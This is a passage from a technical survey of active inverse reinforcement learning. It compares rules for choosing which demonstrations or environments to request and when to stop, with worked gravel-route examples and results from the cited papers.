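The choice of policy also depends on the demonstrator model. In BROIL's grid experiment, a temperature of $\tau=0.1$ allowed for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator, and one robust policy departed from the demonstration in one state. At a much lower temperature, that policy followed the demonstration everywhere. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, point out that people sometimes act to communicate a goal instead of achieving it. Under a Boltzmann model, an expert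 who makes an exaggerated detour to teach the robot about gravel would appear either careless or extremely averse to gravel.

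## Deciding which demonstration to ask for next and when to stop

A cautious policy limits the damage from a preference that the demonstrations left out, but only the expert can reveal that preference. If the expert has time for a few more demonstrations, the learner can use the posterior over rewards to help choose the most useful ones to request. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced this approach, called active IRL, in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

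### The query loop

Active IRL repeats four steps:

1. Compute the posterior over rewards from the demonstrations so far, and choose a policy based on it.
2. Score each state from which the expert could start.
3. Ask the expert for a demonstration from the state with the highest score.
4. Add the demonstration to the data and return to step 1, until the policy is good enough or the expert runs out of time.

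In one of Lopes and colleagues' examples, a learner moves along a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, and the hidden reward peaks at 0.15. From the expert's first six actions, all near the ends of the line, the learner could tell only that the peak was between −0.8 and 0.8. It then asked for the expert's action at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, roughly halving the range each time, and its policy was then correct. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) developed this idea into an algorithm with a bound on the number of queries.

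The expert can answer with a single action or a whole trajectory. Single actions are easier to analyse, but Cui and Niekum point out that people are not used to choosing the best action for one state without context. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) add in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a driver would find it more natural to drive in a simulator for a while than to label unrelated snapshots.

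Any method that produces a posterior can be used for step 1, including QVIRL, which its developers also used to choose demonstrations. But the posterior has to be reliable. Bajgar and colleagues tried AVRIL, the variational method whose intervals were too narrow in the QVIRL tests, and found its uncertainty estimates unsuitable for choosing queries.

The methods differ mainly in how they score states in step 2.

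### Uncertainty about the expert's policy

Lopes and colleagues ask where the learner is least sure how the expert would behave. Each reward in the posterior implies a softmax policy, and therefore a probability for each action. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal intervals and let $m_{a,k}$ be the share of the posterior for which the probability of action $a$ falls in interval $k$. The score of a state with $A$ actions is

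$$\bar H(s)=-\frac1A\sum_a\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_{a,k}\log m_{a,k}.$$

It is zero if every plausible reward implies nearly the same action probabilities, and it grows as they spread out.

How much it helps to choose which states to query depends on the reward class. On a 15-by-15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, the learner needed about a third as many demonstrated actions as with random queries. Lopes and colleagues found no apparent advantage on a 10-by-10 grid where every state had its own independent reward. In that case the learner can infer little from an action in one state about what to do in others, so no state is a much better query than the rest.

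The rule can also waste queries on states where the learner already knows what to do. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states, here called X and Y, and an expert with $\tau=0.5$.

| State | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 (10%) or 3 (90%) | 2 (10%) or 3 (90%) | 0.860 |
| Y | 5 (50%) or 7 (50%) | 1 | 1.0 |

In Y, action 1 is certainly better. However, the expert's exact probability of choosing it depends on whether it pays 5 or 7, so there are two equally likely policies, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. In X, the rewards of the two actions are equal with probability 0.82, and each action is better by 1 with probability 0.09. These three possible policies have an entropy of

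$$-0.82\log_2 0.82-2\times0.09\log_2 0.09=0.860\text{ bits}.$$

The learner therefore asks about Y, although the answer cannot improve its policy. Asking about X would have reduced its average regret there from 0.09 to about 0.02.

These scores count every distinct policy separately. With the ten intervals that Bajgar and colleagues used in their experiments, the example no longer shows the problem at $\tau=0.5$. Both policies in Y choose action 1 more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so they fall in the same interval and Y scores 0. But the problem returns with a noisier expert at $\tau=5$, where the scores with ten intervals are 0.436 for X and 1.0 for Y.

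### Value-at-risk of regret

A learner that cares about its own performance can look for states where its policy might do badly. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score each state by

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[V^*_r(s)-V^\pi_r(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_r(s)$ is the best value obtainable from $s$ under reward $r$, $V^\pi_r(s)$ is the value of the learner's policy $\pi$, and $r$ varies over the posterior. With $\alpha=0.95$, the regret from that state stays within the score with a probability of 95 per cent. The policy $\pi$ is the best one for the most probable reward.

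Uncertainty that has no effect on the policy's regret does not raise the value-at-risk score. In one example, every route from the right-hand side of a grid crosses a blue cell. Under Lopes's rule, the learner asks its second question beside a blue cell, even though no answer could help it avoid blue. Under the value-at-risk rule, it asks that question beside a yellow cell, which it can avoid.

In 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, the value-at-risk rule reduced the policy's loss faster than Lopes's rule or random queries. Brown and colleagues also tested a second kind of query, in which the robot shows a trajectory and a person marks the good and bad parts. The improvement over random queries was modest for this kind, which they attribute to most states being informative anyway. In a grid with few informative states, random queries needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring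 the worst loss below 0.01.

The rule also takes little compute once the learner has its posterior. For the queries about good and bad parts, the learner learned more per query with an earlier method based on information gain, but that method took 866 seconds to choose each query, compared with 0.01 seconds for value-at-risk.

The weakness is that regret measured from one state may come from a mistake much later. Bajgar and colleagues describe two junctions in a row. At the first, one action gives a reward of +2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second, where one action gives +10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is better at either junction. With $\gamma=0.9$, a learner that chooses wrongly at both has a regret of $4+0.9\times20=22$ from the first junction, compared with 20 from the second. These mistakes are likely enough that 22 and 20 are the values-at-risk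 at $\alpha=0.9$, so the learner asks about the first junction.

If the robot is equally likely to start at either junction, its average regret is 10.5. A reliable answer about the first junction would reduce this to 9.5, while one about the second would reduce it to 1. The example assumes that the expert gives only one action, because a full trajectory from the first junction would pass through the second and settle both.

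### Action entropy and the jail state

Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) designed a rule for full trajectories. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the learner averages the expert's action probabilities over the posterior to get a prediction $\hat\pi^E$, then scores a starting state by the total entropy of these predictions along the trajectory it expects:

$$\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\hat\pi^E}\Big[\sum_{s_t\in\xi}H\big(\hat\pi^E(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

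Here $\xi$ is a trajectory that starts in $s$. However, predictions can be uncertain even when the learner has nothing left to learn. Bajgar and colleagues show this with a "jail" in the corner of a grid, which the agent can never leave and where all five actions have the same effect. A Boltzmann-rational expert therefore chooses among them uniformly at random, which gives the highest possible entropy at every step. The jail gets the top score, so the learner requests a demonstration there. The expert's random actions are equally probable under every reward, so the posterior and the scores stay the same, and the learner keeps requesting demonstrations in the jail forever.

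This can happen without exact ties. On a grid with random rewards, the same rule brought little further improvement after about 50 queries, because the learner kept querying states with several similarly good actions.

### Information gain about the reward or the regret

The way out is to separate the learner's ignorance from the expert's randomness. For a single action $a$ in state $s$, the expected information about the reward is

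$$I(a;r\mid s)=H\big(\mathbb E_r[\pi_r(\cdot\mid s)]\big)-\mathbb E_r\big[H(\pi_r(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

where $\pi_r$ is the expert's policy under reward $r$. The first term is the entropy of the prediction, as in the jail example. The second is the entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward. In the jail the two are equal, so the score is zero. Bajgar and colleagues call the rule based on this quantity Reward-EIG, for "expected information gain", and extend it to full trajectories.

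Reward-EIG suits someone who wants to know the reward, such as a biologist studying what motivates a mouse in a maze. A robot builder cares more about the policy, and the learner may already know to avoid a state without knowing exactly how bad it is. Bajgar and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, PAC-EIG (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which aims for a policy whose regret is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

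An obvious approach would be to seek information about the policy's total regret, but that can fail. Suppose the learner's chosen action pays 0, and of two others one pays +50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which. Its regret is certainly 50, so there is no information to gain about the regret, although asking the expert would clearly help. PAC-EIG avoids this by comparing the policy's choice with each alternative action separately:

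$$\max\big\{0,\;Q_r(s,a)-Q_r(s,\pi(s))\big\}.$$

The policy's choice is "correct" relative to an alternative if this difference is zero, "approximately correct" if it is below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, and otherwise "not correct". The score is the expected information about all these labels. The learner estimates it as follows:

1. Draw samples of the action values from the posterior, and work out the labels for each sample.
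2. For each sample, simulate a trajectory that the expert might produce from the proposed starting state.
3. Calculate how probable that trajectory is given the sample's labels, and how probable it is overall.
4. Average the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities.

In step 3, Bajgar and colleagues multiply the average probabilities of the separate actions. This is exact for a single action but only approximate for a trajectory, because all the expert's actions follow from the same reward.

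A variant multiplies each difference by how often the policy visits the state, so that mistakes in rarely visited states matter less.

The gravel example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the expert has $\tau=1$ and can start at the junction of the gravel and floor routes, or beside a table with two equally short ways round it and no gravel nearby. The learner currently prefers the gravel route, which is better for two of the three possible values of $g$.

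| Scoring rule | Gravel junction | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the policy (bits) | 1.58 | 0 |
| Value-at-risk of regret, $\alpha=0.95$ | 5 | 0 |
| Action entropy (bits) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Information about the reward (bits) | 0.72 | 0 |
| Information about the regret labels (bits) | 0.70 | 0 |

Only action entropy sends the learner to the table. The two information scores are close because the expert's choice mainly reveals whether $g$ is above or below 5, which also determines the better route.

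### How the rules compared on grids

Bajgar and colleagues ran each test with 16 random seeds and up to 150 queries. The expert's actions were noisy, with $\tau=0.25$ in the first two tests and 0.5 in the third.

The first test used a small grid with a jail, a known goal and three types of obstacle whose penalties the learner had to infer from full trajectories. With the action-entropy rule, the learner queried only the jail and learned nothing useful. With either information-gain rule, it found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 cases.

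The second test used a 10-by-10 grid in which every state had its own random reward and the robot could start in only two places. The expert gave one action at a time. The variant of PAC-EIG that weights states by how often the policy visits them did much better than the other rules. By the fiftieth query, the true regret was zero, and the learner had a policy whose regret was below 0.1 with at least 90 per cent probability under its posterior. Unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and value-at-risk, so the improvement seems to come from the weighting.

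In the third test, the robot could start anywhere on an 8-by-8 grid. The value-at-risk rule did roughly as well as both information-gain rules, and all three beat the other methods. Bajgar and colleagues call value-at-risk a strong option despite their counterexample. It is a sensible default for single-action queries, especially since the learner can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. The weighted information rule is worth the extra work when the robot will always start from a few known places.

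Active queries helped here even when the rewards in each state were independent, whereas they did not help under that condition in the experiments of Lopes and colleagues. Better scoring rules may partly explain the difference. In the second test, the restricted starting positions may also have contributed, since they made many states irrelevant to the policy.

None of these experiments involved people or continuous states. Computing the posterior took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes per query, and scoring the states added almost no time. An expert might therefore have to wait several minutes between demonstrations, even on a small grid.

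### What the guarantee assumes

PAC-EIG has a guarantee that the learner will not get stuck. Suppose that no policy yet has a regret below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Bajgar and colleagues proved that there is then some state where one more action from the expert gives, on average, at least

$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/\tau}\big)^2}{4A^2(A-1)^3S}$$

units of information about the labels, where $S$ is the number of states.

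The proof starts from the fact that a policy with high regret must choose a clearly inferior action in some state. In that state, the posterior gives some weight to the policy's action being the best and some to another action being clearly better. A Boltzmann-rational expert would behave differently in these two cases, so the expert's choice is evidence about which one is true. The learner starts with finite uncertainty, and each query removes at least a fixed amount of it on average, so the learner eventually reaches the target.

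The guarantee assumes that

- there are finitely many states and actions;
- the learner knows the dynamics;
- the expert is Boltzmann-rational, with a temperature that the learner knows;
- the learner can compute the posterior and the scores accurately, from a prior that describes the possible rewards correctly.

The theorem's upper bound on the number of queries is about 9 trillion for the 10-by-10 grid, while the learner in the experiment needed about 50. The theorem also covers the unweighted rule, not the variant that performed best in that test. Its practical value is therefore mainly the assurance that learning continues, which the action-entropy rule lacks.

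If the dynamics are unknown, the learner cannot simply ask for a demonstration from any state it chooses. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces AceIRL, an algorithm for this case that explores the environment to learn about its dynamics and the expert's policy together.

### Bounding the regret of a learned policy

To know when to stop, the learner needs to bound its regret without knowing the true reward. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) draw rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ from the posterior, calculate the policy's regret under each one, sort the results and read off the value-at-risk. Because the scale of the reward is arbitrary, they fix the sum of the absolute feature weights at 1. The method works for any policy, including a hand-written one, and for incomplete demonstrations.

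Earlier bounds were too loose to use because they allowed for any reward, however poorly it explained the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum used 200 random 9-by-9 grids to compare their bound at $\alpha=0.95$ with one from Syed and Schapire's work on feature totals.

| Demonstrations | Value-at-risk bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

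The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. The true regret was within the value-at-risk bound in 98 per cent of cases and within the older bound in all of them.

A driving simulation shows why it helps to use the posterior. From one 100-step demonstration of safe driving, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies. One avoided collisions but preferred the right-hand lane, another ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. The value-at-risk bounds on their regret were correctly ordered, at 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44. A worst-case bound based on feature totals ranked the safe policy last. Its lane preference made its totals very different from the demonstrator's, whereas collisions change the totals little because they take up little of the driving time, even for a bad driver.

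The bound fails if the learner assumes the demonstrator makes far fewer mistakes than it does. When the demonstrator chose at random in 20 per cent of steps, bounds computed with $\tau$ between about 0.1 and 1 were accurate, but those computed with $\tau=0.02$ often understated the true regret. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, also from 2017, but described the best choice of prior for such bounds as an open question.

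### A rule for when to stop

The same paper defines demonstration sufficiency as having enough demonstrations to bring the bound below a chosen limit. In one small example, the value-at-risk fell almost to zero after two of three planned demonstrations, while the worst-case bound required all three. The value-at-risk fell early because the third demonstration would have added no information about the reward.

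Choosing the limit is awkward when it is in units of reward, whose scale means little to a user. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore normalise the regret:

$$\text{normalised regret}=\frac{V^*_r-V^\pi_r}{V^*_r-V^{\text{rand}}_r},$$

where $V^{\text{rand}}_r$ is the value of choosing actions uniformly at random. A score of 0 means the policy is as good as possible, 1 means it is no better than random, and a policy can score above 1 if it is worse than random. The robot stops asking when

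$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[\text{normalised regret}]\le\varepsilon .$$

For example, with $\alpha=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner stops asking for demonstrations once there is a 95 per cent probability that its policy loses at most a tenth of what a random policy would lose.

The value-at-risk itself comes from a limited number of samples. With 100 samples, the obvious estimate at $\alpha=0.95$ is the 95th smallest regret, but by chance this may be too low. To allow for this, Trinh and colleagues use the $k$th smallest, where $k$ is large enough that

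$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\ge 0.95 .$$

Each of the $n$ samples falls below the true value-at-risk with probability $\alpha$. The sum is the probability that at most $k-1$ samples fall below it, in which case the $k$th smallest is at least the true value-at-risk. With 100 samples, this means using the 99th smallest. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest does not give 95 per cent confidence.

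The formula assumes independent samples, but successive rewards from a typical sampler are similar. Brown and Niekum reduced this problem by keeping only every twentieth sample.

If the robot already has a safe but mediocre policy, a builder can instead ask whether the new policy is better by a chosen percentage. Trinh and colleagues apply the same method to the improvement, but use a lower bound rather than an upper one.

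### How well the stopping rule worked in simulation

Trinh and colleagues tested the rule on a grid, a driving task, a lunar-landing game and a task where a robot had to reach a goal smoothly while avoiding lava. They compared it with two simpler rules. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy has not changed for a set number of demonstrations. Under the validation rule, it sets aside one of every few demonstrations and stops when its policy agrees with all those set aside.

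They scored the rules by how many demonstrations each needed and by F1, an accuracy measure that falls when the robot stops too early or keeps asking when its policy is already good enough. A perfect F1 score is 1.

- On the grid and driving tasks, the value-at-risk rule had an F1 score near 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, and it needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer but was much less accurate, because a policy can stay the same for several demonstrations just because they all show similar things.
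- On the other two tasks, which have continuous states, the value-at-risk rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.
- Across the tasks, its F1 scores were significantly higher than those of the convergence rule but not those of the validation rule. Its main advantage over validation is therefore that it saves the expert's time.

These results used randomly chosen demonstrations. On the grid and driving tasks, letting the robot choose the state with the highest value-at-risk reduced the number of demonstrated states by about 13 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. This is small compared with the 3.45-fold difference Brown and colleagues found in a grid with few informative states. If most demonstrations are informative, a good stopping rule may save more of the expert's time than a good query rule.

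The rule's accuracy stayed above 95 per cent until about 30 per cent of demonstrations were suboptimal. However, stopping too early is the more dangerous error, and the rate of that error passed 5 per cent once about 20 per cent of demonstrations were suboptimal.

### The rule with human demonstrators

Eleven people then taught a simulated agent through a web page, one action at a time, without knowing which stopping rule was in use. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the learned policy matched what they had intended. The threshold for the value-at-risk rule was 0.3.

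| Stopping rule | Grid: states needed | Grid: rating | Driving: states needed | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Convergence | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Validation | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The reductions in the number of demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The study therefore shows that people could stop sooner, but not that they preferred the resulting policies.

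With human demonstrators, the value-at-risk rule needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations than in simulation, probably because people choose more informative examples than a random sampler does. It needed fewer even though 14 per cent of people's actions on the grid and 8 per cent in the driving task were suboptimal. An active learner might improve less on a thoughtful human teacher than on the random demonstrations used in most experiments, though the study did not test this.

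### Asking about the gravel

The gravel example can now be finished. The robot will work in a room with gravel, and an expert with $\tau=1$ can demonstrate from the junction between the short route over the gravel and the long route over the floor. The robot follows the best route for the most probable value of $g$ and stops when the 95 per cent value-at-risk of its regret is 0. (Before any query the three values are tied, and it takes the gravel because that is better for two of them.)

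| Expert's choices so far | $g=1$ | $g=3$ | $g=10$ | Robot's route | Value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | gravel | 5 |
| Short | 52.5% | 47.1% | 0.4% | gravel | 0 |
| Long | 1.6% | 10.5% | 87.9% | floor | 2 |
| Long, long | <0.1% | 1.4% | 98.5% | floor | 0 |
| Long, short | 13.7% | 81.2% | 5.1% | gravel | 5 |

If the expert takes the short route, the robot stops after one demonstration. The value of $g$ could still be 1 or 3, but the gravel route is better in both cases. If the expert takes the long route, there is a 12 per cent chance that the gravel route is better, so the robot asks for another demonstration. It stops if the expert takes the long route again.

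The last row shows that the decision to stop is sensitive to $\alpha$. After one choice of each kind, the probability of $g=10$ is just over 5 per cent, so the value-at-risk is 5 and the robot asks a third time, whereas it would have stopped at $\alpha=0.94$.

The table uses plain regret because normalised regret is always 0 or 2 when there are only two routes. It also uses exact probabilities. A robot that estimated them from 100 independent samples and corrected for sampling error would have only a 57 per cent chance of stopping after two long routes, but with 1,000 samples it would almost certainly stop.

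The robot can stop with the wrong answer. If $g$ is actually 10, the expert takes the short route by chance 0.7 per cent of the time, after which the robot would stop and lose 5 units on every run. An expert who has overlooked the short route is a more serious problem, because two long routes from that expert also satisfy the stopping rule. It is worth asking whether the expert knew about the short route before accepting the result.

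The robot should also calculate its regret for the room where it will work. In a room without gravel, uncertainty about $g$ adds nothing to the value-at-risk, so the robot could stop asking for demonstrations without learning about gravel.

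## Choosing the environments in which the expert demonstrates

A learner can't infer the reward for crossing gravel from demonstrations in a room without gravel, however well it chooses the starting states. But builders can often change the environment, and moving obstacles, altering a load or changing the conditions in a driving simulator may take less effort than recording another demonstration. The learner can then choose the environment as well as the starting state, and ask for demonstrations where they would reveal the most about the reward.

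### Why a second environment can settle the reward

Even if we know the expert's policy in one environment perfectly, the reward function we infer from it still has one free number per state. The expert's choices depend on the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes next, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes. A second environment changes what comes next but not the immediate reward, which can help us separate the two.

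In the earlier three-state example, a robot goes from A to C directly or through B. With $\gamma=0.99$, the demonstrations fit equally well if the step towards B is worth 99 more and the step from B to C is worth 100 less. If the builder adds a ramp so that the step towards B carries the robot straight to C, the expert's choice at A depends on the reward for that step alone, and an extra 99 would be obvious.

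*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* turns this idea into a system of equations. Each expert's policy determines the reward up to an unknown value function, $v_1$ or $v_2$. If both experts have the same reward, the two expressions for it must agree for every state and action:

$$\tau\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb E_1[v_1(s')\mid s,a]=\tau\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb E_2[v_2(s')\mid s,a].$$

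With 100 states and 4 actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations fix the reward up to an added constant. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future at different rates.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a test for "enough" that a builder can run before collecting any data. Let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and $S$ the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

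$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_A} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_A}\end{pmatrix}=2S-1 .$$

Two versions of a 100-cell grid passed the test although they differed only in how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring cell, which was 40 per cent of moves in one and 20 per cent in the other. The recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

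Sometimes the reward can't be fully identified. If the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the wind, then a bonus for every step taken in a north wind doesn't affect the agent's choices in any environment. Such a bonus rarely matters to a builder, so the same paper gives a weaker condition. Demonstrations are sufficient for a new environment if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. On a windy grid, demonstrations from four experts, each with a different wind pattern, met this condition, and the recovered reward produced the optimal policy under a new pattern even though it differed from the true reward. Restricting the reward to known features also helps. In a model of company investment, demonstrations from two environments could not identify a general reward, but they exactly identified one that was a weighted sum of three features.

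These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy perfectly. With finite data, a pair of environments can pass the rank test and still be of little use, because nearly redundant equations turn small errors in the estimated policies into large errors in the reward. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that conditions sufficient for known policies do not guarantee a transferable reward from finite demonstrations. They measure the difference between two environments by the angles between the sets of reward changes that each leaves undetected. Constant shifts go undetected in every environment, so the smallest angle is always zero. If the second smallest is large enough, demonstrations in both environments yield a reward that transfers to any dynamics. If even the largest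 angle is small, a reward learned in one environment works well in the other.

The environments must also differ in the right way. Demonstrations in two gravel-free rooms with very different layouts may determine the rest of the reward, but they provide no more information about $g$ than demonstrations in one such room.

### Letting the learner choose the tasks

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates. If the learner can use any dynamics, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. If it must choose from a fixed set of environments, choosing greedily is nearly optimal.

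*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a hidden part that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy on the road, and a known part for each task, such as parking the car. If the learner can set the known part, it can search for the hidden part by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In each state, the expert either stays or leaves for a neutral state worth 0, and staying shows that the hidden and known rewards add up to at least 0. If every hidden reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

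In the gravel example, varying the length of the floor route can serve the same purpose as the bonus. If an expert who always takes the optimal route crosses the gravel when the floor route has six steps but not when it has three, then $g$ must be between 2 and 5. Of the three candidates, only $g=3$ fits.

When a learner doesn't control the order of its tasks, it may never identify the reward, but it can limit its mistakes. Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the reward at its centre. Each time the policy falls short by more than $\varepsilon$, the expert demonstrates, and the demonstration rules out half of the region. With $d$ unknown numbers in the reward, the learner makes at most about $2d(d+1)\log(4\sqrt d/\varepsilon)$ such mistakes, or 385 for $d=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. This bound assumes that a demonstration shows how often the expert's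 policy visits every state. If the expert gives single trajectories instead, the bound grows by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### Looking for the environment where the current reward does worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments with the posterior over rewards. For each candidate environment $P$, their learner finds the policy with the lowest average regret, then asks for a demonstration where even that policy does badly:

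$$\max_{P}\;\min_\pi\;\mathbb E_{r}\big[V^*_{r,P}-V^\pi_{r,P}\big].$$

Suppose the available rooms have gravel and differ only in the length of the floor route. With six steps of floor, the lowest average regret is 1.67, which is higher than for any other length. With eleven steps it is zero, because the gravel is never the worse route. An impossible room also scores zero, since no policy could do better there. If the highest score is zero, planning on the average reward is already optimal in every room.

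In a maze with three goals and strips of lava, the learner chose three layouts and saw two demonstrations in each. It located all three goals and all the lava. Learners that used one fixed maze or random mazes missed some of the goals.

For larger problems, they replaced the posterior with a set of rewards, each inferred by AIRL from one environment. The table shows how well newly trained policies performed in ten environments where the expert had given no demonstrations. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert. Every method had 50 demonstrations.

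| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| Half-cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Using several environments usually helped, but the evidence that choosing them helps is weaker. Chosen environments did better than random ones in two tasks, by margins not much larger than the uncertainty, and slightly worse in the other two. In the swimmer task, behavioural cloning did best, apparently because the cloned behaviour still worked when gravity and the body changed. In the maze, more demonstrations in one environment did not significantly improve AIRL, as one would expect if the problem was ambiguity.

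The method has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. It also requires a lot of computation, because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Curvature as a measure of information

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee. The learner has a fixed list of environments with known dynamics. In each of $n$ rounds, it picks one and sees $m$ demonstrations there. The reward is a sum of known features weighted by $\theta$, and the expert maximises reward plus entropy at a known temperature. The aim is to keep the largest loss across the listed environments small.

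They measure what an environment $P$ can reveal by the curvature of its best achievable value,

$$\mathcal H_P(\theta)=\nabla^2_\theta V^\star_P(\theta).$$

As in the single-environment analysis, $v^\top\mathcal H_P v$ reflects how strongly behaviour responds when the weights change in direction $v$. The directions where it is positive make up the identifiable part of the reward. These directions depend on the environment but not on the true weights.

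The gravel example has one unknown weight, and the curvature is $p(1-p)/\tau$, where $p$ is the probability that the expert crosses the gravel. The table assumes $g=3$ and $\tau=1$. Its last column lists the approximate number of demonstrations needed to estimate $g$ with a standard error of 0.5.

| Room | Expert takes the gravel | Curvature | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor route of 4 steps | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
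| Floor route of 6 steps | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| Floor route of 11 steps | 99.9% | 0.0009 | 4,400 |
| No gravel | never | 0 | no number is enough |

A room is most informative when the expert finds the choice difficult, but which room that is depends on $g$, which the learner is trying to infer. A learner that wrongly believed $g=10$ would expect to learn the most from the room with the eleven-step route, but would learn almost nothing there.

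### Asking where the most remains to be revealed

The algorithm therefore starts with a warm-up that does not rely on the estimated reward:

1. Go through the environments in turn ("round-robin"), collecting demonstrations in each, until the warm-up ends.
2. Fit one reward to all the demonstrations with the min-max objective. For each environment, leave out the directions it can't reveal, so that sampling noise doesn't push the estimate along them.
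3. Calculate each environment's curvature at the current estimate.
4. Ask for demonstrations in the environment with the most left to reveal, then return to step 2.

Step 4 compares what an environment could show with what the learner has already seen. If $\mathcal H_k$ is the sum of the curvatures from the first $k$ rounds, the score is

$$G_k(P)=\max_{v}\frac{v^\top\mathcal H_P\,v}{v^\top\mathcal H_k\,v},$$

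where $v$ runs over the directions that at least one environment on the list can reveal. Villin and colleagues proved that, after a long enough warm-up, the loss in environment $P$ is at most $G_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment. So the environment with the highest score is also the one where the bound on the loss is worst.

Suppose a list has nine similar rooms with gravel and one with carpet, and the costs of gravel and carpet are both unknown. Round-robin puts two of every twenty demonstrations in the carpeted room. Under the scoring rule, each gravel room's score is 1 divided by the total number of demonstrations so far in all nine, and the carpeted room's score is 1 divided by the number in that room. The learner therefore alternates between gravel and carpet, and ten of every twenty demonstrations show carpet.

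### How fast the loss falls

After the warm-up, provided it took no more than half of the rounds, the loss in every environment on the list is with high probability at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{n\,m},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the list can reveal, and $d_\star$ also accounts for noise in the demonstrations; with deterministic dynamics it equals $\tau d_U$. This extends the $1/n$ rate for a single fixed environment to environments chosen as the data come in. Since only the total $nm$ matters (up to a very large $m$), a builder who finds it hard to rearrange the room can collect several demonstrations before each change.

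The length of the list of environments affects the warm-up but not this bound. The corresponding bound for round-robin has that length in place of $d_U$, so active choice has the better guarantee only when the list is longer than $d_U$, as in the example with ten rooms and two unknown costs.

For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term of order

$$G_\perp(P)\,B^2 .$$

$G_\perp(P)$ is the curvature in the new environment along directions that no environment on the list reveals, and $B$ is the limit on the length of the weight vector. If the robot will work in a room with gravel and no room on the list has any, this term stays the same however many demonstrations the expert gives. Lowering $B$, a form of regularisation, would reduce the term, but the bound then holds only if the true reward's weight vector is within the new limit. If it isn't, the builder has to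 add a room with gravel to the list.

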